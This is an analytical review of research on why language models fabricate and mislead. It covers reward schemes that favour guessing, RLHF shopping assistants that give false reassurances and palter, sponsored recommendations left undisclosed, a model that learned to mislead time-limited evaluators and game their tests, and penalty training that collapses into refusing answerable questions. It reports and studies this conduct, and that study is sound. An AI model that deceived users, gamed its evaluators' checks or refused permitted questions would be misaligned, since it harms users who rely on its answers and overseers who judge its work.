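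There is good evidence that rewards can train models to guess rather than decline to answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on competition mathematics. A correct answer earned one point, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned nothing, as in most benchmarks. The researchers instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. After training, they tested each model on three sets of unanswerable questions. In eleven of the twelve tests, the model declined to answer at most 9% of the questions, and in the other it declined 16%. For some models, the refusal rate fell by more than 80% from its level before training.

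Shi and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced a tenth of the problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a point. The ordinary training had never rewarded abstention, and the models had all but stopped abstaining. After the new training, Llama 3.1 8B declined 79% of a set of unanswerable word problems, compared with none after the ordinary training. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed and declined only 4%. The starting models and the training algorithm were the same, so the difference must come from the new problems and the reward for them.

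*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) also compared rewards. Withholding the reward from any answer that contained incorrect content reduced hallucination more than the other methods tested. Rewarding answers based on a language model's general judgement of their quality increased hallucination in long answers.

But rewards don't explain all fabrication that appears after pretraining. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* followed open models through post-training and found that the rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Most of the rise came in the first stage, when models learn to imitate example answers and receive no reward. The models also cited far more sources after post-training, so they had more chances to invent one. The study concludes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could show that the reward causes fake citations.

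The influence of benchmarks on developers is harder to establish. Artificial Analysis says that when errors go unpenalized, laboratories as well as models have an incentive to attempt every question. This is plausible, since developers advertise their benchmark scores, but it is an argument about motives rather than a measurement. OpenAI released GPT-5 mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, so accuracy can't have been all the company cared about.

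The LessWrong post raises a related objection. If developers train models to do well on benchmarks that reward guessing, why do the leading commercial models hallucinate less as their scores rise? The post covers only the paper's abstract and introduction, and its author acknowledges that the rest might contain an answer. One possible answer is that newer models know more, so a model that always guesses would still make fewer errors. To settle the matter, researchers have to look at the questions a model can't answer correctly.

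The post also raises the question of whether developers could train a model to guess only in multiple-choice tests. The theory doesn't rule this out, since a model can often distinguish an exam question from an ordinary request. Exam scoring alone therefore doesn't explain why models guess outside exams. Another reason may be that training never taught them to treat the two differently.

Another possible cause is that the grader doesn't know the right answer. Kalai and colleagues mostly imagine a grader who does, and who gives no credit for a wrong one. The LessWrong post suggests that graders in post-training often don't know the answer, so a plausible falsehood can earn full marks. Penalizing errors would then do little good, because the grader wouldn't notice them. The two explanations call for different remedies, and both could be true of the same model.

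In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the whole approach. They argue that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, stores associations between words and has no representation of the world. Because it must always produce a next token, they say, it can't choose to withhold an answer, and where its training data is thin, it produces whatever continues the pattern. On this view, changes to scoring affect only surface behavior, and only an external check can prevent hallucination. They report that their own system, which compares a model's claims with a structured database and forces the model to abstain if a claim fails, never let a false answer through.

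This success shows that an external check can work where a database covers the subject, but it doesn't show that training can't work. A model must produce a next token, but that token can begin the sentence "I don't know". Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that models can learn to abstain, but say the models would only be reproducing a pattern of words, with no internal basis for deciding when to abstain. The experiments on models' internal states make this hard to defend. Some components help models separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and models do this less well when researchers remove those components. Shi and colleagues' models also learned to decline unanswerable factual questions after training only on mathematics, which suggests that they had learned more than a phrase that goes with certain problems.

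Right-or-wrong rewards can therefore make models guess, and developers who want high accuracy scores have a reason to use them. Nobody seems to have shown how much of the fabrication in commercial models comes from this pressure. A developer could find out by training two copies of a model in the same way, but selecting the best version of one by accuracy and the best version of the other by a score that penalizes errors.

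### How often current models answer wrongly

Artificial Analysis has run a public test with such a penalty since November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure what models know without search tools or documents. The original version had 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. The main score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so abstentions neither add nor subtract points. At launch, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

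The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news report, gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, and describes the rate as a share of all answers. That is impossible, because the two figures add up to more than 100%. Gemini failed to answer 46% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 88% of those, which is about 40% of all questions.

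The two shares measure different things. People who rely on a model need to know how many of all its answers are wrong, while those checking whether it bluffs need to know what it does when it lacks the right answer. Learning more facts can reduce a model's wrong answers without making it any more likely to admit ignorance when it lacks the right one.

The table gives both shares. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones. The last two rows come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* at the start of November 2026. This version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its accuracy and net scores are not directly comparable with the older ones.

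| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | original | 54% | about 40% | 88% | about 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | original | 43% | about 33% | 58% | about 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |

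Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the list. It was wrong on about 22% of questions, fewer than either of the older models. But it gave wrong answers to about two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon got fewer questions right but made less than a quarter as many errors, which gave it the highest net score. If each error subtracted three points instead of one, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2.

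Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, so it was wrong on at most about 4% of all questions. Since it was not among the top three for net score, it must also have answered fewer than half of them correctly. It may have declined some questions it could have answered correctly, which the hallucination rate doesn't measure.

In about a year, the rate for Google's leading models fell from 88% to 11% or less. The change of questions is unlikely to explain much of this, because removing easy questions mostly removes ones that models got right, which don't count toward the rate. The fall also rebuts part of the LessWrong objection, because greater knowledge alone would not make a model decline more of the questions it can't answer. Google may have trained its models to abstain because public tests had begun to penalize errors, as Kalai and colleagues hoped,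 but it could have had other reasons, such as complaints from customers.

Developers have moved in different directions. In the spring of 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model on the original test, at 57%. But according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, it gave more wrong answers than its peers and admitted ignorance less often. A version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate at the time, 17%.

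In these figures, a model counts as hallucinating whether it makes up a date or misremembers one it learned in training, so none of them is strictly a rate of fabrication. The test also consists of factual questions in an exam-like setting, so a model that scores well may still invent a customer's mood when filling in a form that requires one.

### A permanent exam

Kalai and colleagues write that language models are always in "test-taking" mode. People also bluff on exams, but most of their experience outside exams teaches them not to. Someone who makes up a friend's birthday, for example, will soon be embarrassed. A model has no such experience between its training and its conversations with users.

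An exam resembles the obligation to have an opinion that Frankfurt blamed for much bullshit, because in both cases saying nothing counts as a failure. But people usually feel this obligation in a particular situation, and it can end with that situation. Petrocelli removed it simply by telling his participants that they could leave out the reasons for Jim's withdrawal. A model that has learned to guess keeps the tendency in its parameters and carries it into conversations that nobody is scoring.

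Guessing in an exam is also more innocent than bullshitting. A student who ticks a box at random misleads nobody, because the examiner knows that some answers will be guesses and has chosen to reward them. The same guess becomes a problem when a model gives it to a user who takes it for information and hasn't agreed to accept guesses, even if the model is doing exactly what it did in training.

Examiners have also tried to discourage guessing. Until 2016, the SAT, a US college admission test, deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. A blind guess then earned nothing on average, because a one-in-five chance of gaining a point balanced a four-in-five chance of losing a quarter. But a student who could rule out one option still gained on average by guessing among the other four, so the penalty was too small to make students hold back until they were fairly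 sure.

Unlike students, models don't always need a penalty to stop guessing. In the LessWrong post's test of newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 admitted that they didn't know Kalai's birthday. DeepSeek's chatbot again invented dates, even when it reasoned at length first, but it admitted that it didn't know when the prompt said it could.

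## Training on human approval

Nobody can write an answer key for most of what people ask a chatbot, such as which television to buy. Developers therefore also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that human raters approve of. If raters can't tell a true reply from a convincing false one, both earn the same reward.

### How ratings become habits

In a typical version of RLHF, raters see two replies to the same prompt and choose one. Paying people to judge every reply a model writes in training would cost too much, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each reply a score, r. The usual formula for the probability that raters prefer reply A to reply B is

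1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Suppose raters choose a reassuring reply over an honest "the listing doesn't say" in 73% of comparisons. The reassuring reply then scores about one point higher. Developers adjust the model's parameters to raise its average score. A model that fully maximized this score would give the reassuring reply every time. Training can therefore turn a mild preference among raters into consistent behavior, although developers usually limit how far training moves the model from its starting point.

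The average reward for fabricating depends on how often raters catch it. Suppose a rater gives 1 point to an answer that seems right, 0.3 points to "I don't know" and 0 points to an answer she discovers is made up. If she catches a fabrication with probability c, fabricating scores 1 − c points on average. Admitting ignorance scores higher only if she catches more than 70% of fabrications.

A rater who can't check an answer is like the judges in Petrocelli's study who knew nothing about Jim. But a model that has learned what satisfies such raters may keep answering the same way when the reader is an expert.

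Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with human evaluators. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and to argue for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. After RLHF, evaluators approved the model's answers 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points more often, depending on the reward model, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that evaluators approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other.

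Carelessness doesn't easily explain this, since evaluators earned twice as much for a correct judgement. The trained model had learned to cherry-pick evidence from the passage or invent it, and a reader with more time could have discovered this. In a similar programming experiment, the model was rewarded for passing each problem's two simplest tests, and it learned to write faulty programs that passed the tests evaluators tended to use.

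### An index of indifference

A model that misleads its raters might be sincerely wrong. Liang and colleagues designed their Bullshit Index to separate that case from indifference. For each statement, let p be the probability of truth that the model gives when asked directly, and let y be 1 if it claims in conversation that the statement is true and 0 if it claims the opposite. The index is

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q))

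Here r is the correlation between belief and claim. The average belief is μ₁ for statements the model claims are true and μ₀ for those it claims are false. The standard deviation of all beliefs is σ, and q is the share of statements the model claims are true.

As an example, the table shows the index for five sets of claims about four statements to which a model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1.

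| Claims, in the same order | μ₁ | μ₀ | r | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.99 | about 0.01 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.65 | about 0.35 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | exactly 1 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | −0.99 | about 0.01 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | none | undefined | undefined |

A sincere speaker and a consistent liar both get a low index, but the sign of r tells them apart.

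The index is undefined for a speaker who always makes the same claim, because the claims never vary. This is an awkward gap, since a salesman who says yes to every question is almost completely indifferent to the truth. When a model says yes almost every time, a few exceptions determine its index.

The index also doesn't measure how strong the beliefs are. If the four probabilities were 0.55, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.45, a model that flatly asserted the first two statements and denied the others would get an index of about 0.08. It would count as sincere even though it was almost completely unsure about all four. The index can therefore show that a model's claims don't follow its beliefs, but not that the claims are much more confident than those beliefs.

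### The shopping assistant

Liang and colleagues applied the index to a simulated online shop. A customer saw the prices of three products and asked which had a feature she needed, such as 8K resolution in a television. Only the assistant could see the specifications. For the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios, the researchers wrote three versions of the specification, which listed the feature as present, listed it as absent, or omitted it. They compared each of two small models before and after RLHF that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction.

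The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| Specification of the cheapest product | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after | Llama 2 7B, before | Llama 2 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| No entry | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

After training on human approval, Llama 3 gave false reassurances more often. When the product specification had no entry for a feature, any definite claim about it was a fabrication, and the rate of false reassurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the prompt stated that the product lacked the feature, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Ignorance can't explain the false reassurances in the second case, because the prompt contained the answer.

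The index rose from 0.38 to 0.67, so the correlation between belief and claim fell from about 0.62 to 0.34. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models still knew the truth but were no longer committed to reporting it. I think this is broadly right, though the models had not become completely indifferent to the truth. After training, Llama 3 was still 30 percentage points more likely to claim a feature when the product had it than when it didn't, down from 76 points before training.

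The belief measure is weaker evidence than the table's counts of false reassurance. When asked directly about a feature, the models had to answer yes or no, even if the specification had no entry for it. A probability near one half could therefore mean either that the model had detected the missing entry or that it hadn't tracked whether there was one. This ambiguity doesn't affect the counts.

### Misleading with true statements

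A seller can also mislead a customer without saying anything false. Liang and colleagues looked for four forms of bullshit in the models' replies:

- **Empty rhetoric** sounds attractive but tells the customer nothing, as when an assistant praises a car's "style, charm, and adventure".
- **Paltering** uses true statements to create a false impression, such as quoting a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks.
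- **Weasel words** avoid commitment, as in "studies suggest our product may help".
- **Unverified claims** are confident assertions without evidence, which overlap closely with fabrication.

One customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Before RLHF, Llama 3 named the two vacuums that had one and recommended the cheaper of them. After RLHF, it recommended a third, even cheaper vacuum whose specification did not list the filter type. It said this vacuum "may meet your requirement" and praised its price and bagless design.

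In the shopping task used for training, RLHF increased paltering by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and weasel words by 26.8%. The increases were much smaller on other tasks, at 8–10% on BullshitEval (2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant) and 4–10% on political questions.

Paltering also did more damage after training. Liang and colleagues scored each purchase from −1, for a product without the required feature, to 1, for the cheapest product that had it. Buying nothing scored 0. Other things being equal, paltering was associated with a score 0.49 lower before RLHF and 0.89 lower afterwards. The drop associated with unverified claims barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.53. Because paltering misleads with true statements, a test that counts only false ones would miss much of the harm.

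But these categories are hard to apply. Another language model, o3-mini, did the labelling. When ten people judged each of 30 scenarios, their agreement on the four forms ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labelling model matched the majority view 70–90% of the time, but a majority is a weak standard when individual judgements vary so much. In a follow-up study, people agreed with the model's labels about 90% of the time, but they had first read its reasons, which probably swayed them.

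Agreement was lowest for weasel words, perhaps partly because the definition counts qualifiers such as "might" and "could", which an honest speaker also needs. "It might have a HEPA filter" is evasive if the specification rules one out, but fair if the specification doesn't mention one.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which tells models to reason before replying, increased empty rhetoric and paltering in every model tested. Empty rhetoric rose by about 21% in GPT-4o mini. Unverified claims rose by 16.4% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell in Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Most of these models weren't specially trained to reason, so the results may not apply to later models that were.

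### Serving a company and a customer

A shop's assistant serves both the shop and the customer, whose interests may conflict. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. When Liang and colleagues told models to serve both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with commercial aims, all four forms of bullshit increased. Unverified claims rose by about 26% in GPT-4o mini and 27% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A company's interest has no bearing on whether a claim about its product is true, so these increases meet the working test for disregard for truth.

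The Bullshit Index didn't change detectably under either this framing or chain-of-thought prompting. It was already 0.95 for GPT-4o mini and 0.99 for GPT-4o, which left little room for a rise. But these values are doubtful, because the paper also reports correlations of −0.48 and −0.13, which would give indices of 0.52 and 0.87. Dividing the correlations by ten gives the published indices, so a decimal point is probably misplaced.

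The choice of scenarios could also have inflated the index. Liang and colleagues used only scenarios in which the assistant knew of a drawback, and tested whether the assistant disclosed it. If a model is nearly certain of every drawback, its beliefs hardly vary, so its disclosures can't correlate strongly with them, no matter how honest it is.

Newer models mislead customers mostly by what they leave out. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to recommend flights for a booking site. The site's instructions encouraged the models to favour sponsoring airlines but didn't require it. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as a comparable one, yet 18 models recommended it more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%.

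When a user had already chosen another airline, the models often brought up the sponsored flight. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers in these replies. But on average, the models failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. Grok presented the sponsored flight more favourably than the user's choice about 95% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did this or disclosed the sponsorship.

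The instruction to favour sponsors explains some of this, just as a required field explains some fabrication, but it doesn't require a model to hide the sponsorship. A small change in the user's request also removed most of the bias. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI. Asking first for a neutral comparison table cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open-weight models and from 53.0% to none in the OpenAI models. The models already had the prices, but the table made them list these side by side before making a recommendation.

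A table doesn't help a user who doesn't know what to compare. When a user in financial distress asked for help and the sponsors were payday lenders, the two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, promoted a payday loan in all 200 trials. The open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000 trials.

Finke and Casper (2026) report in *Corporate Loyalty* that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that created them. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec forbade steering users through "selective emphasis", and under Anthropic's published rules, Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests when helping users. A rater who had never heard of a controversy would be unlikely to notice that a reply had left it out.

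### Does approval training still have this effect?

The shopping experiment used models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained on a single task. The trained models came from an earlier paper, *RLHS*, by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in which Llama 3.1 70B simulated the customer and chose the preferred replies. Real customers might be harder or easier to please with vague promises.

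The models' replies before RLHF already read like those of a finished assistant, so the models had probably been through some post-training. If so, the experiment shows the effect of a further round of training on immediate satisfaction, rather than the effect of RLHF in general. Commercial developers can also give raters instructions about accuracy and use automatic checks, neither of which this experiment included.

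*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found a much smaller effect in somewhat newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and 20 simulated readers chose between pairs of them. Training then reinforced the winners. Although the prompts told the models to stay truthful, the paper counted an increase in some kind of harmful content in nine of ten comparisons. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 188.6%, but only from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches went from 2.3% to at most 2.6%, and disinformation in its posts fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%.

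The effect may have been larger in the shop than in the sales pitches because the shop's customer asked for one particular feature, and saying yes was almost certain to please her. A writer of sales pitches can make them more appealing in many ways without inventing anything.

Comparisons between finished models are harder to interpret. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues had models talk to a simulated listener in four settings, such as persuading a buyer to view a house (*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, 2025). Eight models misled the listener in about 26% of their turns without being told to deceive, and models trained with RLHF averaged 43%. But those models may also be better at pursuing a goal, and the goal here was to persuade.

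In the same work, Abdulhai and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reduce deception. They penalized a model according to how far its statements left the listener's beliefs from the truth, and it deceived 77.6% less than other instruction-tuned models. The problem therefore seems to lie more in what developers reward than in reinforcement learning itself.

No one seems to have published a comparison of a leading commercial model before and after approval training, perhaps because outsiders rarely have access to the earlier version. In the booking experiment, many such models put a sponsor ahead of the user, but the experiment doesn't show whether RLHF taught them to. The large differences between developers suggest that the details of training matter a great deal.

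### Rating answers after their consequences

*RLHS* proposes asking for the rating after the user has seen how things turned out. When a customer buying a television rates an assistant at the end of their conversation, she has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and her prediction depends on what the assistant has just told her. The assistant can therefore get a better rating by raising her hopes. If she rates it after the television has arrived, raising false hopes no longer improves the rating.

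Liang and colleagues simulated the outcome because waiting for real deliveries would be slow and, in areas such as medicine, letting bad advice harm people for the sake of training would be wrong. A language model played a customer who read the assistant's reply, chose a product or none, learned whether it had the feature she wanted, and only then gave her preference.

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training, but the average value of the purchases fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and value both rose, and the value ended above zero. Hindsight ratings also worked for restaurant recommendations and advice on courses, and in a study with human users they improved both the users' choices and their satisfaction. Although the training covered only shopping, the model trained on hindsight ratings also did better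 than the model trained on immediate ratings on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The model trained on immediate ratings did worse on that test than it had before training.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most evidence linking RLHF to sycophancy is observational and often can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm. The shop comparison kept the same starting model and algorithm and changed only the information behind the ratings, so the false reassurance must have depended on when the customer gave her rating.

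Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation need not be perfect, because its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. But an error lowers the rating only if the simulation reveals it. The shop simulation can reveal errors because someone wrote a specification for every product. If a simulator has the same wrong date as the assistant, it will confirm the mistake. Many false answers also have no consequences that the user would notice. The visitor who hears the wrong date for the bridge may go home satisfied and never find out.

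Ratings given in hindsight can also reward a bluff that happens to succeed. If ratings followed the purchase scores exactly, buying a suitable product at the lowest price would earn 1 point, buying an unsuitable one would lose 1 and buying nothing would earn 0. This is the exam rule with a penalty of one point, so an assistant would gain on average by sounding certain whenever it was more than 50% sure that the product had the feature.

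A developer also needs a reason to prefer the later rating. According to *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), a developer's own interest in keeping users engaged creates a conflict of interest, but feedback that tracks users' benefit does not. Correcting a model's replies doesn't remove the developer's interest in engagement, which can influence the next round of training. A shop that earns more from hopeful customers than it loses on returned televisions would have a financial reason to keep asking for ratings at the end of the chat.

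## Training models to admit ignorance

When a developer has an answer key, training doesn't have to depend on what raters notice, because a program can score a wrong answer differently from "I don't know". Researchers have used such scoring to train models with example answers, penalties for errors and rewards for accurate confidence. OpenAI has also tried a separate reward for admitting faults afterwards.

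Most of these methods reduce confident errors on questions like those used in training. The model's answers may now depend more on what it knows, or it may only have learned to say "I don't know" after certain kinds of prompt. In the second case, it might stop doing this when the prompts are worded differently.

### Imitating "I don't know"

The simplest method is to show the model examples in which the right reply is "I don't know". The developer first has to find out what the model doesn't know. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 answers to each training question. If none was right, they replaced the correct answer with "I don't know". They then trained the model to imitate the revised answers, a method known as R-Tuning.

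Training a model only on correct answers teaches it to state things it has no basis for. When Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way, its average rate of wrong answers on four sets of factual questions rose from 53% to 75%. R-Tuning lowered the rate to 34%, but the rate of right answers also fell, from 32% to 20%.

A model trained to admit ignorance on one kind of question can also decline too many questions of another kind. After R-Tuning on factual questions, a model declined 91% of a set of school mathematics problems and solved only 2%, down from 83% before. Excessive caution may not fully explain this drop, because training on correct answers alone also cut the success rate, to 16%. Both methods taught the model to give an answer without working it out, which probably ruined its arithmetic, and declining a problem it could no longer solve was the right response. When Wei and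 colleagues used the model's own worked solutions as examples instead, it still solved 80% of the problems and declined fewer than 1%.

### Penalizing errors in training

In reinforcement learning, developers can use the scoring of an exam with a penalty as the reward:

reward = 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, −L for a wrong answer

Wei and colleagues set L to 1. Their algorithm samples several replies to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer and one "I don't know". If both score −1, neither is above average and the model learns nothing. If "I don't know" scores 0 instead, it beats the average and the algorithm reinforces it. But if the other reply is correct and scores 1, "I don't know" is below average and becomes less likely.

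The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, the set of factual questions used for training, when the model could consult retrieved documents. Each abstention rate is 100% minus the rates of right and wrong answers.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Reward of 1 if correct, −1 otherwise | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
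| Reward of 1, 0 or −1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Scoring abstentions separately from errors reduced right answers by 3.7 percentage points and wrong answers by about 20 points. The model abstained on 34% of the questions when the reward for abstaining was 0.5, and on 15% when it was −0.5.

Mohamadi and colleagues used the same rule with different penalties. They first trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong. It abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones.

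On competition mathematics, a larger model trained without a penalty got 88.6% of the problems right and 11.4% wrong. A penalty of 1 nearly halved errors, to 6.25%, and lowered the share of right answers by only one percentage point. A penalty of 10 reduced errors to 2.75%, but the model declined 34% of the problems and got about 63% right. It gave up roughly three correct answers for every error it avoided. That trade is worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but not for a student who wants homework help and can check the answers.

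Users can recover some of the lost answers by passing declined questions to a model that declines less often. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this with four models in order of decreasing penalty, from 10 to 1. Together, the models got 88.5% of the problems right and 6.9% wrong, hardly better than the model with a penalty of 1 did alone.

A single model that adjusted to the penalty stated in its prompt would be more convenient. But when Mohamadi and colleagues trained one on randomly chosen penalties, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between penalties of 0 and 10, compared with 34 points between models trained for one penalty each. Each specialized model had learned a fixed level of caution, which is useful but doesn't account for how much a mistake would harm a particular user.

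### When a model stops answering

Penalizing errors can also make a model refuse everything. Suppose half the training questions are easy, with a 95% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. If a right answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3, and a refusal scores 0, the model gains 0.8 points on average by answering an easy question and loses 2.6 by answering a hard one. Answering everything therefore loses an average of 0.9 points per question. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, but training may first make the model less likely to answer any question, easy or hard, because even that raises its average score.

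Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why the model may then get stuck. If it answers a question with probability a, the training signal for answering more or less often is multiplied by

a(1 − a)

This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. A model that almost never answers therefore has almost no chance to learn that answering easy questions is rewarded. Developers usually include a pull towards the original model to prevent drastic changes, but the same factor multiplies that pull, so it fades as the model stops answering, which is when it is needed.

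Che and colleagues found that penalties on hard training questions stopped Qwen2.5-1.5B from answering easy ones. They tested the model on 500 factual questions it could answer. When forced to answer, it was right at least 94% of the time. Yet within ten training steps, the median probability that it would answer fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard training questions and changed nothing else, the median stayed at 1.000.

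A developer could easily miss that a model is learning not to answer. Its average reward rises towards zero as it answers fewer questions, so the training curve looks like steady improvement.

Models don't always collapse into refusal, and those that do sometimes recover. Che and colleagues chose a mix of questions on which answering everything lost points, and made the model decide with its first token whether to answer or refuse. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, collapsed just as fast but began answering again after more than 6,000 steps. In Mohamadi and colleagues' experiment with logic puzzles, the model abstained on every puzzle when the penalty was 20. With a penalty of 10, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but only 10% by step 300.

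Some training algorithms also change the penalty, without the developer intending it, by dividing each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. If seven replies abstain and the eighth is wrong, the wrong reply gets the same weight whether it lost 1 point or 9. A model that mostly abstains then trains as if the penalty were 1, and learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Wei and colleagues used such an algorithm, but their penalty was already 1.

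### Rewards for accurate confidence

Che and colleagues recommend training the model to answer every question and state its confidence, then deciding which answers to withhold. Since the model always answers, it can't get stuck refusing.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained a model this way, using a method they call RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

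C − (q − C)²

If the answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward reaches its maximum, p², when q equals p. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 points on average if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it claims to be certain. Because p² increases with p, the model also earns more by giving the answer most likely to be correct. Without the first C in the formula, the model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

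Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would sometimes lack the evidence. The table gives the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) for HotpotQA and six other sets of questions.

| Reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
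|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the confidence reward almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. When the model trained only on correctness was told to analyze its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the improvement came mainly from the reward rather than the prompt.

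The improvement carried over only partly to new subjects, where the model's stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average. The model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

A model trained with RLCR always answers, so the training doesn't reduce the number of wrong answers through abstention. RLCR changes whether the model admits that an answer is a guess, and under the working test, an admitted guess doesn't count as disregard for truth.

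Che and colleagues note that under the formula, a model gains little by improving on questions it nearly always gets wrong, because p² is almost flat near zero. They therefore give correctness more weight than confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the original formula but also uses the confidence a model expresses about its reasoning.

### Deciding outside the model

Once a model reports its confidence, software can use that confidence to select which answers to show. The outside threshold that Moon tested works even with models that have had no special training, because it converts a model's rating of its own answer into a realistic probability. If answers that the model rates as 95% likely are right 60% of the time, the software treats 95% as 60%.

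The conversion is essential to the outside threshold. Without the conversion, the outside threshold scored −0.89 points per question on OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, at a threshold of 0.75. Always abstaining would score 0. The score was −0.04 with a conversion based on 100 questions, 0.02 with 200, and 0.04 with all 2,540.

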